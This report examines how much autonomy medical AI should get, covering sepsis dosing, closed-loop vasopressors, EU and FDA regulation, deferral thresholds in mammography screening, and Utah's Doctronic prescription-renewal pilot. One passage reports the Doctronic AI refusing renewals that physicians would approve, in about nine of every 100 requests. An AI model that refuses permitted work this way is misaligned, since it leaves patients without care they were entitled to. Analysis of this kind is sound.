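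The best-known AI for this task makes slower decisions than the example assumes. Researchers at Imperial College London developed the AI Clinician with reinforcement learning, a method by which software learns the sequences of actions that lead to the best results. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that they trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, divided into four-hour blocks. For each block, the software assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor in septic shock. A ten-minute check takes about 4% of a four-hour block, and the patient's existing treatment can continue during it.

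Evidence that the AI Clinician's suggestions are safe is hard to collect because, as Festor and colleagues point out, there is no agreed best treatment to compare them with, and researchers cannot let the software experiment on patients. A dose may also raise blood pressure immediately, damage the kidneys days later and affect survival weeks later, so the result depends on which outcome the software is designed to improve. Some of the same researchers have since tested its behaviour against four defined clinical hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). Such a test can expose known dangers but doesn't show that patients do better.

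Doctors seem able to recognise very bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive-care physicians to treat a mannequin in a simulated ward. Each physician handled six sepsis cases, choosing doses of fluid and vasopressor for each before seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made two of the six recommendations unsafe by setting the doses far too high or too low. The physicians said that if a machine were about to carry out the recommendations, they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones.

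If 20 of every 1,000 AI recommendations were unsafe, reviewers like these would stop about 17 of them, along with 284 of the 980 safe ones. Only about one interruption in 18 would prevent an unsafe dose. The other patients would have to wait for treatment, though it would not necessarily be worse, because the doctor may choose another reasonable dose.

Real reviewers might catch fewer errors, because the physicians in the simulation were under no time pressure and the unsafe doses were extreme. Real reviewers might also stop fewer safe doses if they had more reason to trust the system. The participants knew that nobody had evaluated the AI in live patient care, which would make most doctors cautious.

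A third option, besides prior review and unsupervised action, is for the AI to change the dose immediately while a clinician checks it. Suppose the clinician notices half of the harmful changes, as in the first example, and reverses half of those before they do damage. The total harm is then 1.5%, lower than with either prior review or no check. This advantage disappears if the drug's effects are irreversible by the time anyone reacts, so designers could limit how much the AI may change a dose before a clinician checks it.

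### Devices that already act alone

Some medical devices already act without human approval because nobody could give it in time. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers an electric shock when it detects a life-threatening rhythm. It will sometimes shock a patient who doesn't need it, but a device that waited for a doctor's permission would be useless for most cardiac arrests outside hospital. A rule that required human approval for all high-stakes decisions would therefore forbid a well-established treatment.

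Closed-loop vasopressor systems are closer to the case of septic shock. They measure blood pressure continuously and adjust the infusion to keep the pressure within a range a clinician has chosen. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled six randomised trials, with 215 patients in total, that compared these systems with manual adjustment by staff.

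The machines were much better at controlling pressure. Patients spent about 34 percentage points more of the time within the target range (95% confidence interval 20 to 47) and 18 points less of the time with low pressure. But the trials showed no clear reduction in complications or time in intensive care. They were too small to rule out an important benefit or harm, since the estimate for major adverse events ranged from an 85% reduction to more than a threefold increase. Most patients were having or recovering from surgery, and many trials lasted only two to four hours.

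Only one of the trials, with 39 patients, concerned septic shock. It tested software that gradually withdrew noradrenaline as patients recovered, a task that is safer to automate than the first hours of treatment. The groups did not differ significantly in days spent outside intensive care. *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy* describes a system that controls noradrenaline, a second vasopressor and fluids together, but it has been tested only in eight anaesthetised dogs.

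These devices lend some support to the case for autonomy in septic shock, but less than they seem to. A closed loop aims for a blood pressure that a clinician has chosen, while the AI Clinician is meant to improve on the clinician's own treatment strategy. Staff can see within minutes whether a closed loop is holding its target, but they may never find out whether a different strategy would have saved a patient who died.

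Automation may be most useful where nobody has time to adjust doses. In *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026), including researchers at a US Army institute, used a laboratory rig to test automatic vasopressor controllers intended for patients in shock from blood loss. The study involved no patients. After an attack or disaster with many casualties, one medic may have to treat several people at once, and without automation, an infusion may go unadjusted.

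### Risk classes in law

The law already requires more scrutiny for riskier medical software, though mostly by controlling what companies may sell. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa. It is in class IIb if the decisions it informs could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and in class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess devices in all three classes before they go on sale.

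The regulation also puts treatment devices in class III if their own diagnostic function largely determines how they manage the patient, and lists closed-loop systems as an example. A device's class under EU law therefore depends on its autonomy as well as on severity. But the class determines how much proof a manufacturer must provide, not whether a doctor at a particular hospital must approve each dose.

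According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an independent assessment, which excludes only some low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves. Article 14 requires designers to make effective human oversight of high-risk systems possible, in proportion to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. People must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article does not require a clinician to approve every decision, so supervisory monitoring could satisfy it.

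These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published in July 2026, postponed them. High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now take effect on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline updated in October 2026. The rules will apply to a separate list of high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients, from 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late, with only one published by October 2026.

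The arrangement may change again before 2028. Manufacturers wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, but the Omnibus left them subject to both sets of rules, according to the trade association MedTech Europe. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate reform of device law. It would move medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's list of regulated products, as *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) explains. The Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to devices directly. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December.

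In the United States, the FDA also sorts devices into three classases by intended use and risk, and the riskiest need rigorous testing before approval. Some software for clinicians is exempt from device regulation if it supports a doctor's decision without overriding it. Freyer and colleagues note that intensive-care systems often don't qualify for this exemption, for instance because they support time-critical decisions. A doctor with no time to examine a recommendation can do little to protect patients from a bad one, so software for urgent decisions is regulated more, even where urgency weakens the case for having a doctor approve each decision.

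### Where grading fails

An AI system assigned a single autonomy level may perform several functions. Doctronic's chatbot, for example, both takes the patient's history and sends the order. An error in the history may be much harder to notice than an error in the order, so a sensible rule might allow the AI to do one on its own but not the other. "AI dosing" for sepsis also covers different functions. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* distinguishes systems that forecast how much fluid a patient will need, systems that estimate whether more fluid would help, and systems that choose a sequence of doses. Regulators should grade each function separately and then test them together, because an error in one can cause errors in the next.

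The level of autonomy also depends on the staff and surroundings, not just the software. An AI that calls for help when uncertain is at Festor's level 3 in a hospital where a doctor answers within a minute, but effectively at level 4 in one where nobody answers at night. Performance can change with the setting too. When independent researchers tested a widely used sepsis alert made by the software company Epic, it detected only 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Regulators who approve a product for a given level would therefore have to specify the staffing and response times the approval assumes, and hospitals would have to check their own results.

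Risk classification can also fail to keep up with how tools are used. Freyer and colleagues say that some AI assistants for clinicians are already on the market without the approval they would need in the EU. Clinicians can begin to rely on a tool for tasks its maker never tested, and an update can give it new abilities. The FDA lets manufacturers obtain approval for planned changes in advance, but this may not be enough for software that changes often and unpredictably. Feng and colleagues would require a new autonomy certificate whenever an agent's tools or environment changed. This would keep the certificate accurate but require frequent reassessment.

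Under graded autonomy, an AI may screen retinas without review because the task is narrow and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for a later test to catch some missed cases. An AI may renew prescriptions without review only for drugs where somebody is likely to notice and correct an error in time, and monitoring should become closer as the number of patients grows. In septic shock, graded autonomy supports trials of supervised closed-loop systems that keep blood pressure at a target a clinician has chosen, but an AI that sets the treatment strategy should still need a clinician's approval.

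## Conditional autonomy: handing difficult cases to clinicians

Assigning one level of autonomy to a whole task ignores the differences between patients. Most retinal photographs are easy to read, but specialists would disagree about a few. Under conditional autonomy, the AI acts alone only in cases that meet stated conditions and hands the rest to a clinician. Computer scientists call the problem of choosing which cases to hand over "learning to defer".

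### The decision rule

Designers first define which cases the AI may handle. A retinal system might accept only adults with diabetes and no other known eye disease, and only photographs sharp enough to read. For each eligible case, the system estimates the chance that its answer is wrong. Most image-reading systems produce a score for how strongly an image suggests disease, and a middling score usually indicates doubt. Designers have to calibrate these estimates against past cases, so that the system is wrong in about 5% of the cases where it estimates a 5% chance of error.

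The system then compares the expected cost of acting with the expected cost of handing over. Let r be the chance that the AI is wrong in this case, q the chance that a clinician would be wrong, and C the harm of a wrong answer. Let D be the harm the patient suffers by waiting and T the cost of the clinician's time. The AI should hand the case over if:

r × C > q × C + D + T

Otherwise the AI should act, so its doubt alone does not justify a handover. If the case is just as hard for the clinician, r equals q and the patient waits without benefit. Sometimes another test is better than either acting or handing over. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives a similar rule, that a doctor should order the test only if it is expected to improve the decision by more than it costs.

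A missed disease and a false alarm rarely do equal harm, so *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives them separate penalties. The paper's system predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon, but the same calculation applies to medicine. A miss has a penalty of 100 units, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. If reviewers never err, the system should hand over a case it is about to call safe whenever the chance of error is above 1%, but a case it is about to call dangerous only when that chance is above 33%.

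Someone has to choose these penalties, and the choice can decide which system looks best. Yu and colleagues describe theirs as illustrative. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) compares ways of deciding when a diagnostic agent should stop gathering information. Raising the assumed penalty for a handover to 25 units made the overall penalty lower for letting the agent decide when to stop than for the paper's risk-constrained method, although neither policy's decisions had changed.

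A manufacturer can set T, C and D through its default threshold, and a hospital can change them by adjusting that threshold. But the hospital bears T, while patients bear most of C and D, so a hospital that sets all three alone is weighing its own expenses against risks to other people. A screening programme or regulator is better placed to choose the values, provided it publishes them and gives patients a say.

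### Dividing 1,000 cases

Suppose 700 of 1,000 cases are clear and 300 are unclear. In the clear cases, the AI errs 1% of the time and clinicians 4%. In the unclear cases, the AI errs 15% of the time and clinicians 8%.

| Cases | Errors by AI alone | Errors by clinicians alone | Errors when divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 clear | 7 | 28 | 7 (AI) |
| 300 unclear | 45 | 24 | 24 (clinicians) |
| All 1,000 | 52 | 52 | 31 |

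Dividing the cases avoids 21 errors entirely because of how they are sorted, since neither the AI nor the clinicians become more accurate. If the system chose 700 cases for the AI at random, there would still be about 52 errors. If it put 100 unclear cases in the AI's group and 100 clear ones in the clinicians', there would be 41 errors, and about half the gain would be lost.

Delay can also cancel the benefit. Handing over the 300 unclear cases prevents one error for every 14 patients who wait, so it is worthwhile only if the combined burden of each patient's wait and the clinician's time is less than 7% of the harm caused by an error. A few days' wait for a second look at a retinal photograph probably meets this condition, but a ten-minute wait during septic shock might not.

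*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in real retinal photographs. Doctors misjudged about 5.5% of them and an algorithm 4%, but dividing the photographs between the doctors and the algorithm cut the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from using the time this freed to have several doctors look at each remaining photograph. A clinic that used that time for other work would gain less accuracy.

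The formula also lets a planner count an AI's error as worse than a doctor's. But the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so even someone who thinks a machine's mistake is ten times as bad as a person's has no accuracy-based reason to give those images to a doctor instead.

### Tests on stored images

CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google, uses past cases to find the range of an existing diagnostic AI's scores in which clinicians are more likely than the AI to be right. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested it on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Based on the AI's score, CoDoC left some mammograms to the AI and sent the rest for this double reading. This combination found as many cancers as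 double reading alone, with 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for the readers.

The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using images from Bangladesh. It cut false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the systems but did not help the two most accurate. For those two, almost no improvement was possible even when the researchers tuned CoDoC on the test cases. If an AI is at least as accurate as the clinician at every level of confidence, handing cases over cannot improve accuracy. Conditional autonomy may therefore be temporary for some tasks, as AI overtakes clinicians on the hard cases too.

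*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested a method called decision referral on German mammograms. The AI scores each exam and labels those with very low scores normal. A radiologist reads every other exam without seeing the AI's assessment, which avoids automation bias at that stage. If the radiologist calls an exam normal but the AI scored it very high, the system warns the radiologist.

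At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the AI alone found 84.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women. It was less accurate than the average radiologist, who found 87.2% and cleared 93.4%. Decision referral, which sends the AI's uncertain cases to radiologists, found 89.8% and cleared 94.3%, and 63% of the normal exams needed no radiologist. So an AI that is less accurate than radiologists overall can still improve screening if it acts only where it is confident.

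These results come from a simulation in which radiologists accepted every warning, but real radiologists might not. The data also contained no cancers that both original readers had missed, so true detection rates would be lower for everyone. Vara, the company that developed the AI, funded the study.

### Trials with fewer human readers

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI triage on women attending routine screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either double reading without AI or AI-supported screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

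AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

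ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20%, which it narrowly did. That is good evidence that AI-supported screening is about as safe as double reading, but not proof that it prevents interval cancers.

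At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports removing the second reader from most exams but cannot show that removing the first is safe. Gommers made the same point to ecancer. The AI both sorted the exams and helped radiologists find cancers, and the trial could not separate the two effects.

England's EDITH trial also keeps one human reader and tests AI as a replacement for the second (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

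### Images that no radiologist would read

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes AITIC, a Spanish trial in which Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. One was double reading without AI. In the other, software labelled 19,917 low-risk exams normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the remaining 11,384 with the AI's help.

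The AI strategy cut reading by 63.6% and found 30 more cancers than standard reading (228 compared with 198), but it also recalled about 220 more women for further tests (5.5% compared with 4.8%). The recall rate rose by almost 15% in relative terms, and the trial allowed an increase of only 5%. OncoDaily is therefore right that the rate failed the test for noninferiority, meaning that it was unacceptably worse. Allegretto incorrectly writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it achieved noninferiority.

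Standard reading found 11 cancers among the exams the software had labelled normal, or about one in 1,800. The true number may be higher, because the trial applied both strategies to the same women and so could not assess interval cancers. Every woman had standard double reading, so nobody's care depended on the AI's label alone.

Studies of chest X-rays show that the benefit depends heavily on where designers set the threshold. In the Danish study *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, software with a very cautious threshold detected 99.1% of abnormal X-rays and missed only one of 617 with critical findings. But it could have reported only 7.8% of all the X-rays by itself, which would have saved radiologists little time.

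A more recent British study, *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), tested software in a silent trial, meaning that it analysed current patients' X-rays but its output did not affect their care. The software labelled 20% of chest X-rays normal. It detected 97% of abnormal X-rays, but about 6% of those it labelled normal were abnormal. The seriousness of the missed abnormalities matters more than their number, since an old healed rib fracture can go unreported, unlike a lung tumour.

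### How handovers fail

**Confident errors.** A threshold catches an error only if the AI's output marks the case as uncertain. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined the software used in the MASAI and AITIC trials. The version in those trials gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. But both versions gave the highest score to only about 45% of interval cancers, the kind that screening misses. Many interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram, though ecancer cites estimates that screening could have caught 20% to 30% of all interval cancers.

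An AI's estimate of its own error may be badly wrong for patients unlike those it was trained on. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in England's health service, without letting it affect care, its thresholds needed recalibrating because of dataset shift. With an outdated threshold, an AI may clear far more patients than its designers intended.

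One safeguard is to measure how far each case lies from the training data and hand over those that lie too far away. Yu and colleagues tried this at ten new river sites, and the check flagged every case. Sending everything to reviewers gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten sites, but only if reviewers never erred and had unlimited time. In a hospital in the same position, the new system would save no work. Retuning the handover rule on local patients may help more. Dvijotham and colleagues did this at a US screening centre where their AI had become less accurate, and the combination of AI and radiologists again outperformed either alone.

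The clinicians' 8% error rate in the worked example may not hold once they see only unclear cases. If it rose to 15%, dividing the cases would be no more accurate than leaving them all to the AI. Seeing only unclear cases could also help, because readers who see disease more often may be more alert to it. In AITIC, radiologists using the AI strategy found a cancer in one of every 50 exams they read, compared with one in 137 across all the women.

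Unclear cases also take longer to read. If a clear case takes one minute and an unclear one takes four, clinicians who read all 1,000 cases spend 1,900 minutes. Handing the clear cases to the AI removes 70% of the clinicians' cases but only 37% of their work. A manager who cut staff by 70% would leave the remaining clinicians with more work than they could handle.

When an AI hands difficult cases to clinicians, patients may have to wait even if there are enough clinicians on average. Suppose the AI hands over 300 cases in a month of 20 working days, and clinicians can see 15 a day. That is enough capacity for the month, but if 25 cases arrive on Monday, ten of those patients have to wait. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore sets capacity limits for each short period, such as a day, instead of averaging over a longer one.

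Each handover also lengthens the wait for everyone behind it. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which is about moderating online posts, proposes weighing this extra congestion against the AI's likely error before sending a case to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) likewise treats the burden of a handover as varying with the state of the queue. In the decision rule, D rises as the queue grows, so the AI should handle more cases itself.

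Letting the AI handle cases it is less certain about when clinicians are busy minimises total harm, but it gives the AI its hardest cases when staff are least able to notice its mistakes. Designers can limit this danger by setting a level of uncertainty above which the AI may never act, however long the queue. They also need to decide how to care for patients above that limit while they wait for a clinician. For example, a patient waiting for a doctor to renew a prescription could receive a few days' supply of a low-risk drug, but there is no similar stopgap for a patient in septic shock.

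### The patient below the threshold

In AITIC's AI strategy, two radiologists read each exam with a risk score of 8, but none read exams with a score of 7. Two women with almost identical mammograms could therefore receive very different amounts of human attention, which seems to violate the principle that a health service should treat similar patients alike.

But every cut-off separates people who are nearly the same. The same Spanish programme invites women aged 50 to 71, although a woman of 49 has almost the same risk as one of 50. Less human attention also does not necessarily mean worse care. In the worked example, the AI errs in 1% of clear cases and clinicians in 4%, so a patient with a clear case has more reason to object to being sent to a clinician than to being assessed by the AI.

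The complaint is much stronger when a service sets the threshold to save staff time. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a study whose researchers chose a cut-off in advance so that the software would exclude about half of the exams from human reading. Suppose the clinicians in the worked example have time for only 200 of the 300 unclear cases. The AI decides the other 100 and makes 15 errors where clinicians would have made eight. Each of those 100 patients has a higher risk of error because the service is short of staff.

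The results from Leibig and colleagues show how this trade-off might look in practice. In the table, only the threshold for labelling an exam normal changes, while the warning system stays the same.

| Normal exams cleared without a radiologist | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None (radiologist alone) | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
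| 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

Suppose a programme with one reader per exam screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have a cancer that screening could find. If the AI cleared 53.1% of normal exams instead of 44.5%, it would save about 8,500 readings and miss about two more cancers. Clearing 73.8% instead of 63.0% would save about 10,700 readings and spare some 900 healthy women a false alarm, but it would miss about nine more cancers. Each step towards less reading leads to more missed cancers than the one before. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the pattern is what one would expect if the AI clears the easiest exams first.

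A programme that chose the setting in the last row could truthfully tell women that it finds more cancers than a radiologist working alone. That would not fully answer a woman whose cancer it missed, because the same software might have found it at a more cautious setting. The programme would also have to explain what it did with the readings it saved.

One way to judge such explanations is to apply the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test that a rule is acceptable only if nobody affected by it could reasonably reject it. A patient below the threshold could reasonably reject a rule that put her at greater risk to save a hospital money. It would be harder for her to reject a rule that moved a radiologist's time to patients who needed it more, because their grounds for rejecting the alternative would be stronger than hers.

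If one radiologist had read each of the 19,917 exams that the software labelled normal in AITIC, the programme might have found up to 11 more cancers, or one for every 1,800 readings. At a minute per reading, each additional cancer found would take 30 hours of a radiologist's time. Leaving the low-risk exams unread is defensible if radiologists need those hours for women who have been waiting weeks for biopsy results, but not if they have time to spare.

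The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, but missed 24 that standard reading found. The 54 were among the exams that radiologists read with the AI's help, and a programme could keep that help while also having one person read the low-risk exams, as MASAI did. Therefore only the time saved, not the benefit of AI assistance, can justify the risk to women whose exams nobody reads.

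A threshold is also harder to justify if it consistently disadvantages one kind of patient. Nine of the 11 cancers that AITIC's software labelled low-risk were in tomosynthesis exams, which build a three-dimensional image of the breast, although fewer than half of the women had one. With so few cases this could be chance, but if the pattern continues, a programme should set a stricter threshold for tomosynthesis. Thresholds that change with the length of the queue spread the risk more evenly, because anyone might be screened on a busy day, but a patient can fairly ask for a limit on how far the thresholds move.

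Conditional autonomy suits retinal screening, since the AI can clear the photographs it reads reliably and a specialist can look at the rest a few days later. It also suits prescription renewal for stable patients on lower-risk drugs, as long as a doctor reviews the other requests before the tablets run out. It offers little in septic shock, where the cases that most need a doctor's judgement are often those in which delay is most dangerous, so any handover would have to go to a doctor already at the bedside.

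## Autonomy extended in stages as evidence accumulates

A rule for handing over difficult cases works only if its designers know how often the AI errs in the cases it keeps. Nobody knows this yet for a new system. Staged autonomy therefore starts with close supervision, reduces it step by step as evidence of safe performance accumulates, and restores it if performance falls.

Hospitals already extend autonomy to trainee doctors in stages. A trainee first watches a procedure, then performs it with a senior doctor in the room, then with one available by phone, and finally alone. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate formalized this practice by dividing medical work into "entrustable professional activities", such as admitting a patient to a ward, which supervisors hand over one at a time as the trainee proves competent at each. A trainee may admit patients unsupervised but still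 need a senior doctor present when inserting a chest drain. Supervisors also judge whether the trainee knows when to call for help and owns up to mistakes, because they cannot watch everything the trainee will do.

### Entrusting, credentialing and licensing AI

Entrustment would let a named AI system do a named task with less supervision once it had a good record in a particular clinic. Credentialing is more formal. Before letting a surgeon operate, a hospital checks their qualifications and past results, then grants privileges for particular operations. It could do the same for software by approving one version for one task in one department and reconsidering the approval every year. In October 2026, Utah's AI office signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organisations to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could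 bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Hospitals could use results from tests like these when deciding what to approve.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in Health Affairs for licensing AI tools, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. These tools increasingly do the work of clinicians, he writes, so healthcare needs common standards for deciding when they are ready to practise. He points out that medicine standardised its own training to protect patients from "unproven practitioners".

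A licence would spare each hospital from judging an AI system alone, and a regulator could suspend the licence everywhere at once. But a medical licence lets a doctor attempt almost any treatment, and leaves narrower limits to hospitals and the doctor's own caution. A licence that broad would be dangerous for an AI, because its competence at one task is weak evidence of competence at another. An AI's licence would therefore have to name the task and the software version.

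Utah officials have sketched a licensing model in slides for the state's medical licensing board. The FDA would evaluate an AI's training, and the AI would then complete a "digital residency" under state monitoring. After that, it would remain subject to enforcement by the licensing division. The officials call this one of several hypotheses and give no length or pass mark for the residency. Utah's current pilots are more like entrustment, because each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for a limited time.

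### Where the comparison with trainees fails

A company can change its software overnight, whereas a trainee who can manage high blood pressure safely can almost always still do it a month later. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, because reviewing physicians had found some of its refusals overly cautious. The tuned system would renew prescriptions that the earlier version had passed to a doctor, and the earlier version's agreement rate for renewals does not cover those cases. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns of a related danger she calls "scope creep". After a buyer accepts an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received.

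AI also makes mistakes that supervisors do not expect. Human abilities tend to go together, so a doctor who understands complicated drug interactions will almost certainly react if a patient mentions being pregnant. An AI might handle the interactions perfectly and miss the pregnancy. Good performance in 250 ordinary cases is therefore weaker evidence of how an AI will handle an unusual case than it would be for a trainee. The Utah Office of AI Policy reported that outside testers who tried to make Doctronic's system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities. Ordinary cases would probably not have revealed them, though the office judged that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

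Reducing an AI's supervision exposes far more people to risk than promoting one trainee does, because one fault in a shared system can affect thousands of patients at once.

Software is easier to examine than a medical trainee in some ways. Testers can run the same 10,000 stored cases through every new version in a few hours, which would be impossible with a trainee. Developers can also record how the software reaches its decisions, and Doctronic's agreement requires the company to log every decision point. So regulators can reasonably demand much more evidence about an AI than about a trainee.

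### The terms of the Doctronic pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the full terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. Doctronic had little direct evidence that its system could renew prescriptions safely. Its proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, co-written by its founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But choosing a treatment for an urgent-care complaint such as a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether to renew a patient's blood thinner.

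The eligible drugs range from vitamin D and antihistamines to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may not renew controlled substances or injectable drugs. Patients must photograph the pill bottle or an old label. If the pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. The AI then asks whether the drug is working, whether the patient has had any blood tests it requires, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong.

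The agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% | Patient satisfaction, time to renewal |

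Under the agreement, physicians check every case in the second phase and check only a sample starting in the third. Fierce Healthcare reported instead that they would check 10% of cases in the second phase.

The original agreement named these measures but set no pass marks, so the only definite condition for moving on was the number of patients. The state has since made the first step harder. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the drug list's classes, which number at least nine, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. This is an improvement because good results with antihistamines no longer count towards autonomy for blood thinners.

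In its May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs. Before each renewal, the AI would ask patients on three drugs that prevent clots about bleeding, recent declines in health such as neurological symptoms, and planned procedures. Any worrying answer would send the request to a physician. These patients would first receive a 30-day supply, then see a physician at about day 90 and have a review twice a year, with current blood results on file. According to the memo, the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the office proposes blood tests for these drugs and for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure tablet, so the original exclusions were evidently not strict enough.

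Doctronic was still in the first phase in August 2026, seven months after launch. Its 12-month term began when the parties signed the agreement, more than two months before patients could use the service, and ended in October 2026. The state's AI office must approve any extension, and it is unclear whether it has done so. On the evidence available, no patient had received a Doctronic renewal without a physician's prior approval.

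### Reading the agreement rates

News reports on the pilot's first five months give agreement rates of 91% and 97%. Both come from the state's data sheet, but the higher one includes renewals that only the second physician accepted. The 91% figure therefore better measures how often one reviewer agrees with the AI.

Physicians agreed with the AI in 69% of the cases where it decided not to renew, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare also reported this figure, but mistakenly as 69% of physicians. The AI was therefore unnecessarily cautious in about nine of every 100 requests, slightly more than the six or seven renewals that the first physician questioned. The state's AI office called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and wrote that it was not rushing to reduce it.

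These rates only partly measure safety. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI missed that a patient's kidneys were failing, the physician would probably have missed it too, and both would have agreed on a dangerous renewal. Doctronic also rated the seriousness of the disagreements on a published scale, and at three months had rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". That is reassuring about the disputed cases, but it leaves out any error that both the AI and the physician missed.

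A different Utah pilot sets a pass mark. Legion Health's system renews medicines for mental health conditions and must hand over any patient who reports suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians must agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short, so the pass mark missing from its pilot could have decided whether it advanced. The comparison doesn't show that Doctronic's system is less safe, because the two systems handle different drugs and the companies may count agreement differently.

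### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient and adjust the dose if necessary. Without that review, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

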